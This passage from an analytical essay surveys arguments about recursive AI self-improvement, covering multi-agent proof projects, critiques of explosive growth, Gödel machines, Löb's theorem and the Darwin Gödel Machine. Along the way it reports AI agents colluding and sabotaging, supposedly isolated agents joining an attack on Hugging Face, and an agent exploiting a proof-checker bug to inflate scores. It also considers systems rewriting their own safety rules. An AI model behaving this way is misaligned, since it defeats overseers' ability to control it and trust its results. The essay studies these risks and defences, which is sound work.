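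The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic then moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, Prove2Me lets people and AI agents work on parts of a proof in parallel. It keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can find a piece that is ready to prove. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes checking them faster. Much of the team's ability therefore depended on how it was organised. The failures also show a limit to Christiano's argument, because a slightly worse team may deliver an unfinished proof, which is worth much less than a finished one.

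People contributed little during the run. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, describes how agents checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued in words. Instances of the same model can evidently catch some of each other's mistakes, which counts a little against Salvaggio's worry about convergence.

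But the agents drew heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's main mathematical library and adapted 106 files from other projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem thinks we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, only about what formalisation can now do. The task also suited a team unusually well because its goal was fixed, it split into thousands of pieces, and Lean could check each one. Running a company or choosing a research programme has none of these advantages.

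Anthropic repeated the exercise in November with much less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that used ordinary software tools and a shared database. No researcher steered it. The team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, and its proof was one-seventh as long. It had a head start that included 47 proved lemmas from the first project and a list of 59 milestones, but it did not use the specialised platform that had rescued the first team. Better models may need less outside organisation, so a collection of agents could come to behave more like a single system.

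### What the view concedes

This view is compatible with fast progress. Drexler expects automated research to accelerate AI development, and thinks people could monitor it without being part of every step. Monitoring may be hard at the speed of the Fermat project, where the agents' own forecasts were sometimes far off. Anthropic's timeline includes a step that the agents had estimated would take weeks, but one of them completed it in two hours and 16 minutes.

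A collection of services could also have great influence, good or bad. Drexler warns that it could empower malicious people, make addictive products more effective and help someone build a dangerous agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggled as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This is encouraging for Drexler's design, in which components have narrow jobs, but less reassuring about an economy in which agents belonging to different owners interact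 as equals.

A collective would not necessarily be easy to understand either. Lean can confirm that the first Fermat proof is correct, but Claude described it as "not readable as mathematics" in its own assessment, which Anthropic published. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file, and Anthropic removed the agents' notes before release because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

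Drexler accepts that neural networks may remain opaque, but proposes to control them by limiting the information and resources that each component receives. This works only while those limits hold. According to METR, in July 2026 hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

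## The view that outside limits would hold all three in check

Drexler relies on limits that developers build into their systems. Other writers think that the world already imposes limits on AI, and that a system could not remove most of these limits by redesigning itself. Institutions change slowly, research gets harder as a field matures, and some events are impossible for any reasoner to predict. Most of these writers still expect AI to bring large changes over many years, but they doubt the extreme versions of the three claims.

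### AI as normal technology

The best-known case of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and adoption spreads through society, sometimes only after laws and organisations have changed. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the rest.

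Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For AI, they cite a study in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the original essay, points to radiologists, whose employment and wages were still rising when he wrote. People use AI much more now than they did in 2024, but having access to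 it doesn't mean they have reorganised their work around it.

Opacity itself slows adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk prediction, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complicated tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in the test data. Institutions that have been misled in this way have good reason to be slow to trust a system whose workings they can't inspect.

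The essay also separates capability from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. To stop those capabilities from turning into dangerous power, they want audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. Most of these measures work on a system's behaviour and permissions, so they don't require anyone to understand its internals.

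They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform people who have AI tools of their own, except in tasks like chess, where they say speed matters a lot. They predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because the best humans are already close to the "irreducible error" in these tasks. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they didn't mean a biological limit, since people can also use the better data and tools that improve forecasts. But people with AI tools can keep up only while they still contribute something to the team, and in chess they eventually stopped contributing.

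A more serious objection is that slow adoption limits how quickly institutions hand work to AI, but not what an agent does without permission. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them first. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that adoption may be slow but rejects the view that AI is merely a tool under human control. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research long before hospitals or courts would use it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis and admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

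### Thorstad on explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenges the claim about self-improvement. He breaks the hypothesis into three parts: the general intelligence of self-improving agents will grow, its growth will accelerate, and this will last long enough to give machines control of humanity's future. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth rate.

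At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Writers on the intelligence explosion usually mean something much faster. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a famous model from 1960, which fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. The comparison is a good warning against extending curves, but growth can be explosive without becoming infinite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

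Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This is a fair objection to David Chalmers's version, which imagines a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The claim that AI will overtake the best specialists in most fields should need much less evidence.

He then argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the US in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, continued only because companies spent much more on research.

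Genewein and colleagues use the same eighteenfold figure to support nearly the opposite conclusion. Training eighteen times as many human researchers takes decades, but a laboratory with AI researchers can run more copies of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, eighteen times as many AI researchers would cost the same after about 15 months. By comparison, semiconductor productivity falls by only about 7 per cent a year. This reply is strong if AI systems can replace human researchers and if ideas in AI don't run out much faster than ideas in chip design did. But it covers only the thinking part of research, and more researchers may also need more computing power for their experiments.

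Thorstad's next two reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If a tenth of a process can't be sped up, then by Amdahl's law the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and mines, factories and power plants take time to build. These limits are real but may be far above the human level. Even a tenfold speed-up in AI research would fit a decade of progress into a year.

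His last reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computation has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and the pattern is similar in weather forecasting and protein folding. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. However, the result depends on the scale used to measure performance, as it does in Bostrom's equation. Every extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to suggest a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate, although it isn't a measure of intelligence as such. It is the length of task, measured by how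 long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes 50% of the time.

Thorstad is more successful in criticising the positive arguments for an explosion. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also equates intelligence with skill at design, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was and worse at designing computers. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an EA Forum post, Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's inference that AI has become easier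 to improve over time. Bostrom based it on an 18-month doubling of hardware and software performance, but intelligence did not double along with it.

Thorstad therefore shows that the best-known philosophical arguments do not establish a long intelligence explosion. His argument does not rule out AI that far surpasses humans, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A system could outperform any human organisation after a fairly short burst of growth, even if that growth then faded.

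### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave an earlier version of the argument from diminishing returns when they disputed Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises Allen's argument that human-level AI needs suitable software as well as fast hardware. To get that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought the necessary understanding was unlikely by 2045 because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes his and Greaves's comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete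 diagram of its anatomy alone, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate systems without understanding them. He had brain scanning in mind, but his general point was right. Developers instead trained networks on text, and built very capable systems without a detailed theory of either the brain or the network. The opacity that worries Yudkowsky therefore also let them get round Allen's brake.

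Further improvement could still slow down. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that the problems an AI must solve to become more intelligent might get harder faster than the AI gets better. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applies the idea to today's laboratories in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that models have become central to building their successors, but argues that an intelligence explosion also requires that the loop run without people, that each round bring a larger gain than the last, and that friction not build up. He expects friction to break all three conditions, so that progress will look closer to linear in hindsight.

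Lambert's first friction is that agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one system. During his PhD he saw great excitement about "AutoML", which searched automatically for better network designs, but it never changed his job. The second friction is that each extra agent adds less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and something from 30 or 40, but few people could think up 300 useful tasks for agents every day. The third is organisational, since people at AI companies will still argue over who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

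Lambert's second friction looks weaker after Anthropic's November run on Fermat's Last Theorem, in which one agent directed 999 others. But a proof is a single goal, so the run doesn't address his point about handling many goals at once. His third friction wouldn't stop a company whose leaders had decided to give most of its computers to automated research.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, combines several of these arguments. He agrees that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmark tasks, and that impressive benchmark gains have sharply diminishing value in practice. Because ideas get harder to find, developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the current pace. He concludes that the feedback loop is still much too weak to sustain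 itself. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration, but he published the essay in September 2026, before METR released its assessment of Anthropic, so that claim needs checking against newer data.

Naam himself offers the best general reply to his position, which is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and he could be the next to do so. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident about where AI will stop, but it doesn't show that an explosion is coming, because progress can beat forecasts for years without being self-reinforcing. The economist Noah Smith, introducing the essay on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion.

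### What no reasoner can predict

Some limits would apply to a system of any intelligence. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson base their argument on chaos, the exponential growth of small errors. Chaos makes a pinball's path unpredictable after about a dozen bounces. Detailed weather forecasts are useful for several days, but after about ten they do worse than historical averages.

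A simple model of an insect population shows how this happens. Let *x* be this year's population on a scale from 0 to 1, and let next year's be

4*x*(1 − *x*)

Small populations multiply under this rule, and very large ones crash. Suppose the true starting value is 0.3000 and a careful survey gives 0.3001. The forecaster knows the rule exactly and makes no arithmetic mistakes. After five years the true population is 0.088 and the forecast is 0.086, which is still good. After eight years the figures are 0.45 and 0.48. After twelve they are 0.55 and 0.15, and the forecast is useless.

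The error in this model doubles every year on average, so an initial error *e* grows to a size *E* after roughly log₂(*E*/*e*) years. With *e* at 0.0001 and *E* at 0.4, that gives the twelve years in the example. Each thousandfold improvement in the survey's precision adds only about ten years, so a survey a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast to about 22 years, and one a million times as precise to about 32. More intelligence would not extend the forecast at all, because the forecaster was already reasoning perfectly.

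Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole.

Readers of their post made the good point that an agent often needs to control a system rather than predict it. An expert pinball player, for example, keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. In the insect model, a population of exactly 0.75 stays there forever, but any small deviation roughly doubles each year. A keeper who counted the insects every year and added or removed a few could hold the population near 0.75 indefinitely without being able to forecast what it would do if left alone, but would need access every year. Chaos is therefore a much better defence against an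 agent that gets one chance to act than against one that can keep watching and correcting. Other agents can also push back, as one reader noted, and they may need much less intelligence to cancel a small disturbance than the first agent needed to plan it.

Missing data is a simpler limit. If the available evidence fits several answers equally well, a reasoner can't work out which is right without new measurements, however long it thinks. Genewein and colleagues add that experiments on organisms, economies and other systems that are hard to simulate have to run in real time.

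Computational hardness is a third kind of limit. Some problems, such as deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, have no general solution. Others are solvable in principle but would take too long. Even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching an impossibly large tree of moves, but existing programs beat every human without playing perfectly. Most results about hardness concern worst cases or exact answers, and Genewein and colleagues point out that good approximations often take far less computation. Ruling out a particular ability would require showing that even a good approximation is too hard, and theorists know much less about that. Some supposed barriers are also only conjectures. The same report cites candidate refutations by AI models of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain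 problems must take to solve.

Heninger and Johnson are right that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but it could still have an enormous advantage over people. One reader imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever people working together at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI could not forecast next month's weather in detail, but it would far surpass any human organisation.

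### The frictions DeepMind lists

*From AGI to ASI* lists seven frictions that might slow or stop progress beyond human-level AI, along with what might offset each one.

| Friction | How it might slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good new training data | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Resource demand | The need for money, chips and energy outgrows supply | Revenue from AI, and more efficient systems |
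| Limits of neural networks | Current methods can't reach human-level generality | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI researchers that choose better experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can score superhuman work quickly and reliably | Tests that AI helps to create and mark |
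| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to caps on AI | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues leave open how large each friction is, but they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. Large groups of AI systems might keep advancing even if individual systems leveled off there.

The abstraction barrier concerns finding new concepts in raw observations and testing them against the physical world, which may be slower than working from existing concepts. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. AI mathematics in 2026 makes it less plausible that AI is generally unable to go beyond human work. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that solutions of a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break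 down in finite time. But such work starts from concepts that mathematicians had already defined.

The evaluation problem has already appeared in experiments. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. The trick would have raised their scores while their mathematics got worse, and a self-improvement loop that relied on those scores would have reinforced the cheating. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to penalise the cheats. The researchers think that such power could have contained the problem, provided that the agents acting as referees could resist persuasion and collusion.

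## How an AI system could redesign itself

How easily an AI system can improve itself depends on which part it changes. A present-day agent consists of a network's weights, the ordinary software around them and the chips that run both. Engineers can replace any of these without changing the others. They can also improve the training data and methods, which produces a better successor but leaves the present system as it is.

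### Four routes

The software around a model is the easiest part of an AI system to change, because it is text that a language model can read and write. It includes standing instructions, stored notes, tools and the code that controls when the model runs. An agent can rewrite this software in minutes and undo a change that fails. Several research systems already do so. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working on a programming task.

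AI companies also use their models to improve the training of the next ones. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, observes that current models help people write code and prepare training tasks faster, while human direction, testing and review help determine which results are kept. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) tested how much of this work an ordinary user's AI can do alone. He asked it in a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so without help, and when asked to improve the result, it tried and evaluated many changes with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that trained it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power was used. The test shows that AI can carry out the steps of training a model, but not that it can design a successor better than itself.

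Designing better chips is a slower route to self-improvement because somebody has to manufacture and install them. Google is taking this route with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent is now a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips, and one of its circuit designs went directly into the next generation of chips.

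Direct editing of weights is the least developed route. Unlike a training algorithm, a system editing weights directly would choose which ones to change because it understood their function. The nearest example in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) is GENOME, which uses evolutionary search, a form of trial and error, on small sets of add-on weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no established evidence that deployed language models can read and control their own weights, which take up far more space than the text a model can process at once.

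### A machine that proves its changes first

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a rigorous design for a self-improving system in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards its actions bring, the resources they use, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The searcher goes through candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now leads to higher expected reward than leaving the program as it is. When it finds a valid proof, the machine makes the rewrite.

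"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A change that saved a second now but blocked a much larger improvement later would therefore fail the test. This is why Schmidhuber could prove that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the reward function.

The drawback is that the machine can't adopt any improvement it can't prove, which rules out nearly all improvements to modern AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests. The tool might help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive its effect.

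Proofs may still be useful for narrower claims. For example, proving that a rewrite never deletes a certain file is much easier than proving that it makes the system more intelligent. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a self-modifying program to attach a proof to each modification, so that chosen properties of the whole system continue to hold. Progress in software verification and language models makes this more practical than it was in 2003.

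### Why a proof system can't vouch for its own successor

An agent that relied on proofs would have trouble approving even a successor that reasoned exactly as it did. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky announced work that he and Marcello Herreshoff had done on this problem. "Tiling" refers to a chain of agents in which each approves the construction of another much like itself.

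Suppose a parent agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a child that follows the same rule and also uses T. By reading the child's code, the parent can establish that the child will take an action only if T proves it safe. To approve the child, the parent must also prove in T that any action T proves safe really is safe. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 shows that T can't establish this for proofs the parent hasn't seen, even though the parent already relies on T for its own actions.

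Löb's theorem applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. To see why, assume that T can prove this statement of trust for some sentence S. Logicians know how to construct a sentence L that says "if T proves L, then S is true". T can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves what L says, which is "if T proves L, then S is true".
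2. T also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
3. Putting these together, T proves S.
4. By the statement of trust, S is true.
5. So if T proves L, then S is true. This is exactly what L says, so T has now proved L.
6. T can check that proof too, so it knows that T proves L. By step 5, S is true.

The argument works for any sentence S. If T trusted itself about every sentence, it could prove that any action was safe, and also that 1 equals 2. A consistent system can therefore trust its own proof of a statement only "when it already knows the answer" (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022). The parent would have to prove each of the child's possible actions safe in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a child that can think of better actions than the parent can.

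One way around this is to give the child a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation could then prove less than the last, and the chain would eventually end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid this decline, but did not offer them as designs for a real agent. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another approach, in which a separate notion of what an agent may assert partly replaces proof. Weaver also mentions the simpler option of restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The difficulty also arises outside AI. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they describe agents that can reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements.

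Löb's theorem is a barrier to certainty, so it doesn't stop an agent that accepts strong evidence, just as people trust bridges and colleagues without proof. But evidence leaves some risk at each step, and the risk accumulates over a long chain of successors. If each successor had an independent 1 per cent chance of being badly flawed, the chance that a hundred in a row were sound would be about 37 per cent.

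### Systems that test their changes

Current self-modifying systems rely on experiments instead of proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, starts with one coding agent. This agent combines a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with simple software that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

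Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real repair jobs in Python projects, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A similar run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were the kind a good engineer might make, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

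Two comparisons show that the design mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off, so the later agents were evidently better at improving agents as well as at the test. When the program kept only the latest version, one bad change made further progress harder. Keeping an archive of earlier versions avoids this problem, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

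The new software also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, scored 19.0 per cent with the original software and 59.5 per cent with the evolved version. Better software evidently lets a model use much more of the ability it already has, but it can't add to that ability, and the machine didn't change the model's weights. People also chose the tests and wrote the rules for selecting agents, which the machine couldn't change.

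Later systems score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results on 60 SWE-bench tasks, of which the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 (56.7 per cent) and a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues solved 47 (78.3 per cent). Liu and colleagues also reported 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. These systems use different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the progress came from better methods of self-modification.

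The changes in method are easier to interpret. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, because an agent that programs well may still produce weak descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers proved that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing this measure perfectly would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's machine. In practice, the program has to estimate it from a limited number of tests. Another system, AIDE², accepts a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent, which is a sensible defence against the sort of cheating that spread through the simulated mathematics conference.

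AlphaEvolve applies a similar search to programs other than its own. Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the agent sped up an important calculation in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so Amdahl's law applies here too. This was still recursive improvement, because the agent sped up the training of the models it runs on.

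People still frame the problems that AlphaEvolve works on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve in safety work, where people also had to check its results on measures it hadn't optimised, work out why those lagged behind, and run it again. The paper recommends such tools for problems that can be reduced to one number or a set of numbers. Making a better successor can't yet be reduced in that way.

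### Opaque weights and trust in a successor

Neural networks are opaque, which makes them hard to redesign as well as to supervise. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to improve itself much by editing its own weights. He compares this to making a person smarter through brain surgery, though with much more precise tools. Ngo expects such a system to change its architecture or training method and then retrain, much as people do with AI systems now.

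The precision of the tools might matter more than this comparison suggests. A surgeon can't record every neuron or undo a cut, but a system with access to its own weights could read each one exactly, alter a copy and test the result. Better interpretability would help both the system and its overseers. For now, though, targeted editing doesn't work on a large scale, while retraining does.

Retraining creates a problem of trust unrelated to Löb's theorem. The successor would be another grown network, so ensuring that it shared the system's goals would be much the same problem AI safety researchers face today. Ngo finds this somewhat encouraging, because a misaligned system might have to solve the problem before it could safely improve itself, which would give people a chance to solve it first.

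This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the system caring whether its goals survive and being careful enough to wait. A system might want to finish its current task without caring what its successors want. It might also be overconfident, or decide that a risky successor was better than being overtaken by a rival. In those cases the chain of successors would continue, and their goals might drift in a direction neither people nor the first system had chosen.

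A cautious system could avoid most of the problem of trusting its redesigned self by keeping its weights and rewriting only the software around them, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It would then be limited by the ability already in those weights. Changing the weights probably offers more room for improvement but gives the system less reason to trust the result.

### Is there an introspection threshold?

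Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think the lack of self-knowledge is a more basic obstacle. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. His answer was a machine that carries its own blueprint. It follows the blueprint to build the new machine, then gives the new machine a copy. Below some minimum level of complexity, a machine can only build simpler ones.

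Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. A self-improving program could therefore read its code, simulate itself for a limited number of steps, score the outcome and write a modified version. It must limit the steps because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. In a 2026 paper that models self-improvement this way, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a self-contained program can have complete, directed control over its own modification only if it contains a description of itself and the means to interpret it. They conjecture that lasting self-improvement without human help also requires both, and find no evidence that current language models meet this requirement.

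The theorem is less of an obstacle than the conjecture suggests. A laboratory can train a better model without a blueprint of its current model's weights, using data, computers and a training program, which is ordinary readable code. An AI system could use the same recipe to build successors without understanding itself, as people already do. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also cite experiments in which models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, or get worse when they have no outside feedback. Poor self-knowledge might explain this, but so might the lack of a good test, which somebody could supply from outside. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue for a more modest requirement in *Position*. They say that self-improving agents must learn to assess their own abilities and adapt how they learn, because existing improvement procedures are too rigid to work across many kinds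 of task.

The paper's result about safety is more convincing. If a program can rewrite all of its own code, it can rewrite any safety rule in that code, so something the program can't modify has to enforce the rule. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recommend giving humans a veto over self-modification and keeping the controls physically and administratively separate from the system.

### Whether to start the process

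Conitzer doubts that people know enough to set conditions for recursive self-improvement. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list some. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to gaining a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI. He thinks the members disagreed because they had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined today's AI with much greater skill at hacking and mathematics, while others imagined a system that ran factories and robots in ways people could still follow. Measures such as stronger passwords would do little about a third possibility, an AI whose concepts people could not understand at all.

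A popular proposal is to have AI systems do the safety research as well. Conitzer replies that if people hand over all of that research, building the system that takes it over is the last alignment work they do, and any mistake they make in it carries over to later systems. He still considers the proposal better than nothing if the process is going to start anyway.

He also asks why anyone would start a process they considered dangerous. Suppose two companies can each begin recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a company a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both companies, so it changes the company's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever its rival does. If *r* is 3/4, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains 1/4 by starting, but both end up at −1/2 if both start and at 0 if neither does. If *r* is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a selfish company.

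The result changes if a second process would add no further damage, for example because either one would destroy the same thing. Once one company has started, the other suffers the damage anyway, so it gains by starting too. Both companies starting is then a stable outcome even when *r* is 3/2, but so is neither starting. A company that could trust its rival not to start would have no reason to start itself. Real companies may disagree about *r*, which makes that trust harder to establish.

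### A test without human judgement

The FAR.AI group also had trouble deciding what counted as recursive self-improvement, for example whether it would still count if people only supplied hardware and approved the system's proposals. Conitzer points out that such approval could become a formality if people no longer understood what they were approving.

Sunehag's stricter criterion requires each successor in a chain of systems to be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work. A convincing demonstration would have to measure both whether the gains compound and whether people are still making the decisions, because these are separate questions.

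Researchers could test whether a system can redesign itself by giving it a broad goal and a fixed amount of computing power, then leaving it alone. The system would have to choose what to improve, design its own tests, train new weights, decide whether the result was better and, if so, hand the work over to it. The successor would do the same, and so on for several generations. Afterwards, outsiders would score every generation on tasks that none of the systems had seen, in case a system had found a way to pass its own tests without improving. Comparing this run with a second one, in which the original system made all the changes, would show whether the successors had become better at making improvements, as a similar comparison did for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

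Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AlphaEvolve is close to passing such a test. Even if a system did pass, people would have given it its first goal, and no one could tell from its scores whether the last generation was still pursuing that goal.

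## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade: the models

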